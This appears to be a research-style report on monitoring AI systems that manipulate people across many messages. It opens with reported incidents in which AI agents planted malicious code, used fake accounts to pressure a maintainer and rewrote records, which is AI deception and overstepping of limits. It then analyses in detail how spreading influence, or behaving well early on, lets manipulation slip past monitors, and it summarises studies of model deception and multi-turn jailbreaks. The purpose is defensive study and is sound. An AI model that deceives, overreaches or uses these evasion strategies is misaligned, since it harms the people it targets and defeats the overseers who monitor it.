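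In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a real person into accepting a request. AISI was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

In the most severe case, which AISI (2026) investigated further, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, stresses that nobody had told the agent to deceive people. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When someone challenged the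 model, it used a false identity to vouch for itself and rewrote the record of its code changes. AISI reported no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 tried to get one approval from one person, as a scammer tries to get one transfer, but it doesn't seem to have spent weeks earning the maintainer's trust. It invented supporters instead of building a reputation, which spread the deception over several identities rather than over time. Any one of the accounts might pass for an ordinary user who wants a change approved. Investigators would need the model's written reasoning and the order of its actions to find out whether it planned this from the start or turned to it after meeting resistance.

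Another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has since behaved similarly. Gooding (2026), in *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges Into Supply Chain Attacks*, describes tests in which it tried to plant malicious code in simulated projects, again using fake accounts. Neither case shows how often such pressure would succeed. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) makes the same caveat about the July incident and other early examples. AISI's security team discovered the July incident through unusual data transfers from its research systems, not through the agent's messages to the maintainer.

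## Why spreading influence over many messages can hide it

Llama Guard missed the romance-baiting scams because each friendly message held either too little evidence of a scam or none. A monitor can add up weak evidence over many messages, but if no single message holds any evidence, it has to compare messages with each other. We can use simple statistics to roughly estimate how much an agent gains by spreading its influence, and when that gain disappears.

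### One suspicious message or sixteen mild ones

Suppose a monitor gives each message a suspicion score. Scores for innocent messages follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds lie between −1 and 1. Scores for manipulative messages follow the same curve shifted up by an amount δ. Assume for now that the scores are independent.

A message-level monitor with its alarm threshold set at 3.09 flags one innocent message in 1,000. If an agent puts all its manipulation into one message with δ = 4, the monitor catches it about 82% of the time.

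Now suppose the agent spreads the same total over 16 messages, with δ = 0.25 in each. A message sets off the alarm only if its score lands 2.84 above its own average, which happens about 0.23% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 16 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00226)^16 ≈ 3.5%.

The same alarm flags 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%, of innocent 16-message conversations, so it can hardly tell the two kinds apart.

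A conversation-level monitor can add the 16 scores together. In an innocent conversation, the total averages 0 with a standard deviation of √16 = 4, because random highs and lows partly cancel. Manipulation raises the average total to 16 × 0.25 = 4, which is one standard deviation. With its alarm threshold set at 2.15 standard deviations, the monitor flags 1.6% of innocent conversations and about 13% of manipulative ones. That is more than three times the message-level monitor's detection rate, but still far below 82%. When every message has the same small shift, no other way of combining the scores catches more manipulation at that false-positive rate.

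### Does total suspicion stay the same?

With n messages, manipulation shifts the total by nδ. The total has a standard deviation of √n, so the pooled signal, measured in standard deviations, is nδ/√n = δ√n. If the agent has a fixed total suspicion T to divide among its messages, then δ = T/n and the signal is T/√n, which falls as the conversation gets longer. But if every message must carry the same δ to have any effect, the signal grows with length.

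| Messages | Caught if total suspicion is fixed at 4 | Caught if each message carries 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97% | 3% |
| 16 | 13% | 13% |
| 64 | 5% | 44% |
| 256 | 3% | 97% |

These figures are for a monitor that adds the scores and flags 1.6% of innocent conversations at every length. It catches 97% of single messages with δ = 4, rather than 82%, because a higher false-positive rate allows a lower alarm threshold. A message-level monitor that also flagged 1.6% of innocent conversations would catch only about 4% of the 256-message conversations in the last column.

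Whether spreading influence over many messages hides manipulation therefore depends on how suspicion relates to influence. If a claim half as strong has half the effect and looks half as suspicious, spreading the influence out doesn't change the total suspicion. The bank chatbot would then raise as much suspicion by frightening its customer about care costs in ten mild messages as in one alarming message. But a message may also need a minimum strength to have any influence. For example, a compliment doesn't flatter someone if it is too faint to notice. An agent that has to exceed that minimum every time leaves more evidence with every message.

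Researchers do not yet know which of these manipulation resembles. Covert arguments had almost no effect in Kalla's eight-week experiment, which hints at a minimum dose, but users may simply have seen too few arguments. Audits of whole message histories find some of what checks on single messages miss, so at least some evidence accumulates. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure both suspicion and influence after every message in the same conversations.

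Even when total suspicion is fixed, an agent can sometimes hide influence better by concentrating it in a few messages. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* studies the same choice in steganography, the practice of hiding data inside innocent-looking files. Someone with a disk full of photos can hide a little data in each or a lot in a few. The split makes no difference to a detector that averages the photos' scores, because the average depends only on the total. But concentrating the data works better against a detector that counts positive scores, because a very high score counts no more than a slightly positive one. In the 16-message example, a single message with δ = 4 raises the expected number of positive scores from 8 to 8.5, while 16 messages with δ = 0.25 raise it to 9.6.

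For the same reason, an operator should not replace a message-level monitor with one that adds scores. If one message in a 16-message conversation has δ = 4 and the rest are innocent, the adding monitor catches it only 13% of the time, because the innocent messages add noise. An operator could run both checks and accept somewhat more false alarms. The agent would still do better by spreading its influence, but only because adding scores is such a weak test over 16 messages.

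### When innocent conversations differ

Scores within a real conversation are unlikely to be independent. A chatbot with a warm manner, or a discussion of care-home fees, might score slightly high throughout without any manipulation. If any two scores in a conversation have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their total is

n + n(n − 1)ρ.

With 256 messages and a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises from 16 to about 82. The manipulation still adds 64 to the total, but the signal falls from 4 standard deviations to 0.78, so the monitor catches about 9% of manipulative conversations instead of 97%.

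Waiting for more messages barely helps, because the signal can never exceed δ/√ρ, or about 0.79. A correlation of 0.1 amounts to giving each innocent conversation its own baseline, with a standard deviation of about 0.32 across conversations. Manipulation that adds 0.25 per message is smaller than this ordinary variation. If the monitor's designers overlooked the correlation and kept the same alarm threshold, the monitor would flag about a third of innocent conversations.

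Ker ran into this problem with photos. The detector had almost no bias on the 14,000 images in the main experiments, but on some other kinds of image it overestimated the amount of hidden data by 0.005 or more, on a scale where 1 means a full image. When its readings were averaged over many images, this small bias caused a great many false alarms, because it looks exactly like a little hidden data in every image. The bias varied with the source of the images, and training the detector on the right kind removed it. A chatbot's operator could likewise compare suspicious conversations with honest ones on the same subject, if it knows which ones are honest.

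The operator can also compare later messages in a conversation with earlier ones. Suppose an agent is honest for 128 messages and then adds 0.25 to each of the next 128. Subtracting the early average from the late one removes the conversation's own baseline, and the signal rises to about 2.1. A monitor given the point where the manipulation began would catch about 48% of such cases. This comparison would miss an agent that manipulated from its first message, and it might wrongly flag an honest conversation that changed topic, such as from savings accounts to care homes.

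### Monitoring a conversation as it unfolds

A monitor that waits for the end of a conversation may raise its alarm after the customer has signed. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a test that decides as the evidence arrives. For each score x, it calculates the log-likelihood ratio

z = ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)],

where f₁(x) and f₀(x) measure how likely that score is for a manipulative and for an innocent message. With the bell curves above, z equals δx − δ²/2. The test adds up the z values and stops when their sum crosses an upper boundary, which means "manipulative", or a lower one, which means "innocent".

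With boundaries at about 4.0 and −2.3, the test should flag 1.6% of innocent conversations and miss 10% of manipulative ones. If δ is 0.25 and the scores are independent, it takes roughly 110 messages on average to reach a decision on a manipulative conversation and 70 on an innocent one. A test of fixed length would need 188 messages for the same accuracy. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

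The test ends once it classifies a conversation as innocent, so an agent could evade it by behaving well for the first hundred messages and manipulating afterwards. Removing the lower boundary so that the sum keeps running would not help much. After 100 innocent messages the sum would average about −3.1, and it would take about 100 manipulative messages to bring it back to zero.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, prevents an agent from building up credit in this way. Its running score is

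S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + z_i),

starting from zero, and it raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Whenever the evidence points towards innocence, the score falls, but never below zero. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses the test for a different purpose, gives an equivalent definition. S is the strongest total evidence over all possible starting points, so the monitor doesn't have to know when the manipulation began.

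With h at 4 and δ at 0.25, CUSUM takes roughly 100 manipulative messages to raise an alarm, and raises a false alarm about once every 2,200 non-manipulative messages. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that when false alarms must be very rare, hardly any method has a shorter worst-case delay, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. But if the bank's customer signs after ten messages, the alarm would probably come too late.

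*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied CUSUM to jailbreaks in which a user leads a model step by step into giving a harmful answer. The system scores the risk at each turn, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and keeps a running total of the difference. On three benchmarks, it wrongly flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations, compared with 11.5% to 23.8% for five filters that judge each turn separately. On average, it raised an alarm slightly more than one turn before the model complied, whereas the filters tended to react too late.

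Adding up evidence accounts for only part of this advantage. SafeDream also uses the model's internal activity and simulates how the conversation might continue, and the researchers trained it on conversations from the same benchmarks. When they removed components one at a time, CUSUM mattered most for preventing false alarms, and the simulation mattered most for early detection. TARS, a method that retrains the model itself to resist jailbreaks, had even fewer false alarms than SafeDream. In these conversations a person was manipulating a model, so a monitor for models manipulating people might need quite different scores.

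### How much influence can stay hidden?

Radio engineers have studied a similar problem, in which Alice wants to send Bob a message without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) measure her secrecy by α + β, where α is the chance of a false alarm when she is silent and β is the chance that Willie misses her when she transmits. Guessing gives a sum of 1, so Alice is well hidden if Willie's best test gives a sum close to 1. In the scoring model, the best test gives a sum of 0.90 when the pooled signal is 0.25 and 0.05 when it is 4.

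Bash and colleagues proved that Alice can hide a number of bits proportional to √n when she uses the channel n times. If she sends more, then as n grows either Willie detects her or Bob can't read the message reliably. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains that the total noise over n uses grows in proportion to n, but its random variation grows only as √n. Alice's total power has to stay within that variation to avoid detection. The number of bits Bob can recover is proportional to her total power, so it also grows as √n.

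The same square-root law follows from the scoring model. An agent that accepts a 13% risk of detection can hide a total suspicion of 4 in 16 messages, 8 in 64 and 16 in 256. Doubling the hidden total takes four times as many messages. An agent can therefore hide more influence by sending more messages, but each message must carry less of it. Ker's photo experiments fit this law. Detection was unreliable when hidden data filled 1% of the capacity of 10 images, and also when it filled 0.1% of the capacity of 1,000 images.

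Whether the law holds depends on how well the warden, Willie, knows the noise level. Bash and colleagues note that if the level fluctuates at random, Willie has no constant baseline for comparison and Alice can send a number of bits proportional to n. The correlated scores have the same effect. At a correlation of 0.1, the agent could hide a total suspicion of 82 instead of 16 across 256 messages, and that total would grow almost in proportion to the length of the conversation.

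The square root law also doesn't apply to a hider who can imitate innocent material perfectly. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* considers this unlikely for complex material such as digital media, because nobody knows the statistics of such material perfectly. Perfect imitation may be easier in conversation. The bank chatbot doesn't need to know how often honest advisers ask about a customer's worries, as long as an honest adviser could have written each of its messages. Then δ is close to zero. The comparison with radio is limited, though, because Alice must alter a physical signal to send anything, whereas an agent can influence someone with messages that an honest speaker might have sent.

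### Evidence that lies between messages

Cicero's promise to England to pull back its fleet looked harmless, and an order to attack Edinburgh is an ordinary move in *Diplomacy*. Neither alone was evidence that Cicero had broken its word, but the two together showed that it had.

In a simplified version, an adviser tells half of its customers that they will need their savings soon and the other half that they won't. An honest adviser then recommends an instant-access account to those who were told they will need the money soon and a locked account to the rest. A dishonest adviser does the opposite. Both advisers send each message equally often, so any score based on single messages has the same distribution for both. A monitor can't tell the advisers apart by adding up such scores, however long it runs, but it can do so immediately by checking whether each recommendation matches what the customer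 was told earlier.

Checking every pair of messages would produce too many false alarms. A 16-message conversation has 16 × 15/2 = 120 pairs, and a 256-message conversation has 32,640. If each comparison had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would flag about 11% of innocent 16-message conversations and almost all innocent 256-message ones. A better monitor might keep a list of promises and factual claims and check each new message only against the entries it could contradict.

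Such a monitor may also need information from outside the conversation. Cicero's attack was in its orders, and the annuity's withdrawal charge was in the small print. Someone would have to read both conversations to notice a contradiction between what Cicero told England and what it told Germany.

### Why most alarms are false

Manipulative conversations may be rare, in which case most of a monitor's alarms could be false even if it catches most manipulation. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is manipulative, and a monitor catches 90% of these while flagging 1% of innocent ones. Out of a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and flag 9,999 innocent ones, so only about 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms would be correct.

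Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer security. In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

P(M | A) = P(M)P(A | M) / [P(M)P(A | M) + P(I)P(A | I)],

where M means manipulative, I innocent and A an alarm. Axelsson considered a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions. Even a perfect detector of intrusions would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention.

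If the conversation monitor caught all 100 manipulative cases, the share of correct alarms would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to about 31%, even though detection would fall from 90% to about 46% if the scores follow a bell curve. Yan and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 8% on one benchmark. At that rate and the same base rate, only about one in 800 alarms would be correct, even if the monitor caught every manipulative case.

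An operator can treat an alarm as a reason to check the conversation again. If the 10,089 flagged conversations went to a second monitor with the same accuracy but independent errors, about 81 of its 181 alarms (45%) would be correct. But independent errors are hard to get, because an honest annuity salesman is likely to look suspicious to both monitors. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules based on waiting times as an alternative to acting on every signal. Such rules could suit slow political persuasion, but a delay of one message may be too long when a victim is about to transfer money.

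Combining evidence from many users would help if the same model manipulated all of them. The monitor caught only 9% of the 256-message conversations with correlated scores. But if each conversation's baseline varies independently, the differences average out, and adding the scores from 25 such conversations gives about a 96% chance of detecting the manipulation. The operator would still need an honest baseline for that model, or it might mistake a warm style for manipulation. A model that manipulated only selected users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained with 2% vulnerable users, would be much harder to detect. If only 2% of conversations were manipulative, the same 96% chance would take about 62,500 conversations.

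## Whether deception and harmful requests are in fact spread over turns

The pooling arithmetic shows that manipulation spread over many messages can be hard to detect, but it doesn't show that models spread their manipulation in this way. Researchers have gathered evidence on whether they do by auditing long interactions between models for deception, and by measuring how often a chatbot complies with a harmful request split into several innocent-looking parts.

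### Fourteen tasks for one supervisor

In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one language model, the "performer", work for another, the "supervisor", on a long project. The performer acted as a consultant to a start-up and had 14 linked tasks, from sizing the market to planning the launch. The supervisor, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, reviewed the work and allowed up to three attempts at each task. It also kept a trust score between −1 and 1, starting at zero. About half the tasks included an event that put pressure on the performer, such as investors threatening to withdraw their money unless a report arrived within two weeks. After the project, a third model, GPT-5, audited the record and marked each round as deceptive or not.

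Eleven models each played the performer 20 times and faced the same events. The share of rounds marked as deceptive ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for DeepSeek V3-0324. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Some events pushed the performer to mislead. In one, the chief executive demanded that the analysis call the product ten times better than all its competitors, although internal data showed it was behind them. But the events didn't require long-term plans. If planning ability encouraged deception, we might expect models that reason before answering to deceive more, but they didn't do so consistently. OpenAI's reasoning models o4-mini, o3 and gpt-oss-120b deceived in 31%, 41% and 76% of rounds, and its GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, in 64%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 deceived in 65% of rounds, less often than the company's V3-0324.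 These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is a weak test of planning's effect.

On 155 rounds that three people also labelled, the auditor agreed with them fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the definition of deception was strict. The performer could rely only on the company's own files, and passing off outside information as internal counted as a falsehood. The auditor was told to flag deception only where there was a plausible intent to mislead, but it couldn't see the performer's private reasoning, so some of what it flagged may have been careless sourcing.

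### How much the whole history added

For four of the models, Xu and colleagues also ran an auditor that saw only the single step after each event.

| Model | Deceptive, judged on a single step | Deceptive, judged on the whole history | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2% | 24.8% | 4.6 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 31.1% | 33.5% | 2.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 63.7% | 12.6 points |
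| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 70.5% | 79.3% | 8.8 points |

The average difference is 7.1 percentage points, an increase of about 16% over what the single-step auditor found. The researchers describe it as 7.1% more deceptive instances. They also write that up to 12.6% of the additional cases were omissions or delayed misstatements several turns after the event. GPT-4o's difference in the table is the same number, so 12.6% is probably the largest gap for any one model and not a share of the additional cases.

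Some deception therefore seems to show only over time, but the single-step auditor's rate was about 86% of the whole-history auditor's. The comparison is rough because the whole-history rates match those for all rounds, while the single-step auditor judged only the steps after events. If events provoke deception, a comparison on the same steps might show a larger gap. However, the whole-history auditor was told to look for contradictions between rounds, and some of its extra findings may be false alarms. It also read the later rounds before judging an earlier one, which a live monitor can't do.

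Two of the researchers' case studies differ in whether a reader needs the earlier turns to spot the deception. In one, Qwen3 cited files from earlier tasks without saying where they came from, and the supervisor approved the work. In the next round, it attributed 33% of customer losses to one cause, though the files gave no such figure for that cause. Xu and colleagues call this a "chain of deception", but anyone who checked the second report against its source would have caught the invented number without reading the first. In the other case, the supervisor told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the round whenever it cited an earlier file. Two tasks later, Gemini said it had "internalized" the requirements for traceable citations and then broke the rule again. A reader would need the earlier instruction to see that Gemini's claim was false.

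Most of the deception was fabrication. In a further test on two models, invented or false information made up 60% to 72% of GPT-4o's deception, depending on the type of event, and 75% to 88% of DeepSeek V3.1's. Omissions and evasive answers made up the rest. Deception designed to keep every message above suspicion would presumably rely more on omission and evasion, since a supervisor can check an invented figure.

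The performers also seem to have deceived in response to immediate pressure. DeepSeek V3.1's deception rate rose from 21% under mild events to 48% under critical ones. GPT-4o's rose from 46% to 65%, then fell to 51% at the critical level, where it tended to remind itself to be accurate. A myopic agent that lies to get out of a difficulty would show the same general rise.

Across the 11 models, those that deceived at a higher rate had lower average trust from the supervisor (a correlation of about −0.8). V3-0324 averaged −0.90, close to the minimum. Deception is probably only part of the reason for low trust, because the supervisor could also lower its trust after consistently poor work. Models that needed more rounds to finish the project also deceived at a higher rate (a correlation of 0.72). Xu and colleagues suggest that these were often the weaker models, which struggled to satisfy the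 supervisor. If so, their long interactions reflected difficulty with the work rather than patience.

One partial exception was gpt-oss-120b, which deceived in 76% of rounds, yet its trust score averaged only −0.18 and the supervisor was on balance satisfied with its work. GPT-4o deceived less often but scored −0.75. The supervisor may have found gpt-oss-120b's deception harder to notice, or the model's work may have been good enough to make up for it.

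Other simulated conversations also contain manipulation visible straight away. In tests of *HRGuard* (2026), a filter for relationship manipulation, single turns scored so high that adding up scores across turns made almost no difference.

### Do tactics shift during a conversation?

A planner might start gently and apply pressure later. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 13,000 conversations between 13 models and a user simulated by GPT-4o. Each conversation lasted four turns and concerned one of 1,000 situations, such as a purchase, a career choice or a personal problem. The tested model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. Another copy of GPT-4o then scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, using the tested model's private reasoning as well as its messages.

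The most common strategies were excessive praise and empathy, claiming to share the user's aims while steering elsewhere, and posing as neutral. Two of the bluntest strategies never appeared: flatly denying facts the user had stated, and refusing to admit an error the user had pointed out.

The tactics shifted over the four turns. Blurring the issue, agreeing with the user's mistaken ideas and blaming problems on the user's outlook were relatively more frequent early on. False evidence, false authority and insincere concessions were concentrated in the middle. Encouraging dependence and using guilt or fear came mainly towards the end. Yue and colleagues describe these as stages in which the model first defines the problem, then shapes what the user believes, and finally applies emotional pressure.

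The scoring rules could account for part of the timeline. A model can score on dependence by withholding a concrete solution for two or more consecutive turns, which it can't do in its first message. An insincere concession also takes time, because the model has to give ground before it can exploit the goodwill. Blurring the issue has a similar two-turn criterion and still came early, so the rules don't explain the whole timeline. But the judge also had instructions to expect strategies that begin in one round and finish in another, and to avoid giving zeros lightly. Its total scores correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.46), and that comparison covered the overall amount of manipulation, not its timing.

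Even a real shift in tactics does not have to come from a plan. A user who asks an open question at first and raises doubts later gives the model different things to respond to at each turn. Before every message, the model was prompted to consider how the user was doing, whether its last strategy had worked and what it would try next. A model that follows those instructions adapts one step at a time. There would be evidence of a longer plan if the model's private reasoning in the first turn named a tactic for the third or fourth, and the model then used it.

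*CogManip* also offers evidence on whether mild influence adds up. The judge rated the simulated user's resistance, meaning how well it kept its own judgement. Resistance fell most consistently as guilt, fear and dependence increased, and most steeply with false evidence, false authority and insincere concessions. The three most common strategies were more weakly linked to resistance, and posing as neutral went with slightly more resistance. This fits the idea that influence needs a minimum strength to work. But the same judge rated both the manipulation and its effect, and no people took part.

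### Harmful requests in several parts

When a user splits a harmful request over several turns, as in the jailbreaks described earlier, the user is the manipulator and the chatbot is the target. Using several turns gives the user a large advantage in these cases.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences, includes four models that never complied when the harmful request came in a single message. When it came in parts, the success rate ranged from 5.0% to 75.7%, despite a monitor reading the user's questions. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites earlier tests in which people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that single-message attacks beat less than 10% of the time. In *D-Judge* (2026), five multi-turn attack methods succeeded 58.3% of the time on average with no defence and 40.4% with the best conventional filter.

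These figures show that a chatbot's refusal of a blunt request doesn't reliably predict its behaviour over a conversation. They don't show how much of the gain comes from spreading the request out, because an attacker with several turns can also adapt to the chatbot's replies. The defence in *D-Judge* suggests that this feedback matters a great deal. It rewrites the chatbot's replies so that an automated attacker misjudges its progress, and it cut the average success rate to 8.6%. Several turns also give an attacker several chances, which help even an attacker that doesn't plan.

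Some attackers learn from whole conversations, as the negotiation agents did. *TRACE* (2026) cites one trained this way with reinforcement learning. To find out what planning adds, a researcher would have to compare such an attacker with an equivalent myopic one.

### TurnGate and the reply that completes the request

If every question in a conversation could come from an honest student, a monitor has to decide when to step in. Blocking the first question would turn away the honest students, and blocking the last reply too late would achieve nothing. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define the right moment as the first turn at which the chatbot's reply would give the user enough information to carry out the harmful aim. In symbols, this closure turn is

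t* = min{t : Suff(x_t, g) = 1}.

Here x_t is the conversation up to turn t, including the reply the chatbot has drafted but not yet sent, and g is the harmful aim. Suff equals 1 if the information in x_t would be enough for a capable person to achieve g, and 0 otherwise. If Suff never equals 1, t* is infinite and the monitor should never intervene.

The closure turn depends on the chatbot's answers as well as the user's questions. Two users can ask the same questions and only one conversation becomes dangerous, because the chatbot gave only general answers in the other. The researchers' monitor, TurnGate, therefore reads each draft reply together with everything before it, then either passes the reply or blocks it and ends the conversation.

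TurnGate's training data consists of generated conversations, 8,000 with a harmful aim in chemistry or cybersecurity and 8,000 harmless ones that use similar technical language. An automated evaluator that was given the aim marked the closure turn. TurnGate, a small model with four billion parameters, receives only the conversation and has to infer the danger from it.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at the closure turn |
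| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen Guard | 13.7% | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's questions | 35.2% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Llama Guard and Qwen Guard received the whole conversation and the draft reply, so missing context can't explain their failure. More context helps only if a monitor is designed to detect the relevant signs. Their developers built these two to recognise content that breaks a rule, and here the draft reply may break none.

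TurnGate stopped 82% of the harmful conversations in time, about half of them earlier than necessary. Its final training stage, which used reinforcement learning, cut misses from 37.9% to 17.7%. Most of that improvement came from early blocks, which rose from 27.8% to 40.9%, while exactly timed blocks rose from 34.3% to 41.4%. TurnGate also stopped one in six harmless conversations. The researchers had deliberately made those hard to tell from the harmful ones, so it should stop ordinary users less often, but how much less is unknown.

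Some of what TurnGate learned applied only to the subject it was trained on. When Shen, Wei and colleagues trained it only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of the harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 20.8% when they trained it on cybersecurity.

### An early signal, once length is fixed

TurnGate acts only when a reply would do harm. A monitor that recognised an attack from its first few turns could act sooner, and Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, tested whether such an early signal exists. They generated 7,525 multi-turn attacks on four models, of which 69.6% succeeded. They represented each message as a point in a mathematical space where, roughly, similar messages lie close together, so each conversation formed a path. A simple program then used features of the path's shape, such as its total length and the timing of sudden jumps, to classify each attack as successful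 or failed.

At first the program distinguished successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 (the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure; guessing gives 0.5). It did this mostly by measuring how long the conversations were. A successful attack stopped as soon as it worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while a failed one always ran to the limit of eight. Leaving out the number of turns made no difference, because a longer conversation also has a longer path.

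The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 when the analysis used only the first six turns of conversations that had at least six. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61, while Llama Guard did no better than guessing. So some signal remains when length is fixed, and it appears early.

The signal is weak, though. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for suspicion scores, an AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to a shift of about 0.74 standard deviations. Even with a shift of one standard deviation, a monitor caught only 13% of manipulative conversations. Holding the length fixed also removed most of the successful attacks, leaving about 640 (12% of the original number) among the remaining 2,926 conversations. These were unusually slow to succeed, so the result may not hold for an attack that succeeds in three turns.

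A more serious limitation for monitoring is that Ozmen and Majumdar compared attacks that worked with attacks that didn't, and included no innocent conversations. The program may have picked up signs that the chatbot was starting to give way, which would help an operator already watching an attacker. Testing whether it could pick out an attacker among ordinary users would require measuring its false-positive rate.

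### How far a chatbot resembles a human target

A harmful request split over several turns is structured like the bank chatbot's approach to the annuity. In both cases, an honest person could have written each message, its significance depends on what came before, and a late alarm is of little use. The foot-in-the-door technique can also be used in split requests, and *TRACE* lists a jailbreak method of that name.

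An attacker whose request is refused by a chatbot can start again in a new conversation, whereas a person who turns down a suspicious request usually remembers it, which makes the next attempt harder. Attackers beat TurnGate on 26% of requests after one round of attempts and on nearly 68% after five. If the rounds had been independent, the figure after five would have been about 78%, so some requests were evidently harder than others.

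Jailbreak results are therefore a better guide to mass scams than to a campaign against one valuable target, where a clumsy early message can end the relationship.

A chatbot without memory also can't use warning signs from one session in the next. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, treats splitting a request across separate sessions as its own category. Within a single conversation, an operator can use a defence like the one in *THRD* (2026), which raises the risk score for the next turn if the chatbot's last reply might have helped a harmful aim. To track risk across sessions, the operator could keep a record for each account, though an attacker may have several. But the lack of memory also hinders the attacker, who can't gain a chatbot's trust through weeks of friendliness if it doesn't remember them, so these experiments don't test the slow trust-building that romance scams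 depend on.

Manipulation also differs from a jailbreak in where the harm lies. In a jailbreak, it lies in the information the chatbot gives away, which is all in the transcript, so TurnGate can check whether the replies so far add up to something dangerous. When a chatbot manipulates a person, the harm lies in what that person comes to believe or do, which may not show up in the transcript. The retired woman may decide on the annuity while writing her list, before she sends another message.

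## Monitors that read the conversation

Researchers need correctly labelled conversations to build or test a monitor. Manipulation is much harder to label than jailbreaks, because people often disagree about whether a message is manipulative.

### Labels that people disagree about

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* includes an attempt to build such a monitor, meant to name the tactic in a chatbot's reply, such as flattery or an appeal to authority, and the hidden aim behind it. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model also labelled replies.

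They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of replies on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each call 30% of replies manipulative. By chance alone they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of replies. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 0.40.

The two researchers agreed with each other at a κ of 0.35 to 0.49, but with the language model at only 0.01 to 0.11. In the example above, a κ of 0.05 would mean agreeing on 60% of replies when 58% agreement is expected by chance. The researchers abandoned the classifier.

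Poor labels also limit what anyone can learn about a monitor's accuracy. Suppose 30% of replies are manipulative and each labeller gets 15% of replies wrong at random. The agreement between labellers (κ) would be about 0.45, near the top of the range the researchers found. A perfect monitor, scored against one of these labellers, would seem to miss 29% of the manipulative replies and to flag 7% of the innocent ones. If manipulation is rare, an operator needs a false-positive rate far below 1%, and nobody could confirm such a rate with labels this noisy.

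More labellers would help if their errors were random. But if they disagree because they define manipulation differently, as philosophers do, a larger panel gives only a majority opinion.

Annotators agree more about what is visible in the text. For *HRGuard*, two annotators had a κ of 0.97 on whether an assistant had refused a request, but only 0.52 on whether it had given harmful help. The DISARM researchers practised on 30 conversations and revised their definitions, then reached 0.82 on a similar measure when classifying how users responded to the chatbot. Clearer definitions might improve agreement on tactics too, though the text of a compliment doesn't show whether it is sincere.

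### Showing people the tactics

The DISARM researchers had no working classifier, so they took the labels from the manipulative agent itself. Before each reply, the agent wrote a plan that committed it to at most one tactic and one hidden aim. The DISARM interface showed that choice to the user. The experiment therefore tests how much accurate labels would help people, assuming somebody could produce them.

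The 488 American participants each chose a topic they were unsure about and exchanged seven to ten messages with the agent, which steered them towards a harmful view. For instance, it might argue for high-risk choices to someone who asked about managing money. About half used DISARM. After the agent's third reply, DISARM showed these participants a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged each manipulative reply, and participants could click to see the phrase, the tactic and the aim.

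Beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the agent's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. The difference was 12.1 points after adjusting for topic (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3).

DISARM may have protected participants more than these figures suggest. Participants discussed statements they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer a second time. If this rise added three points in both groups, DISARM removed nearly all of the agent's influence. On the other hand, people who have just learned that a chatbot was manipulating them may not want to admit that it changed their minds.

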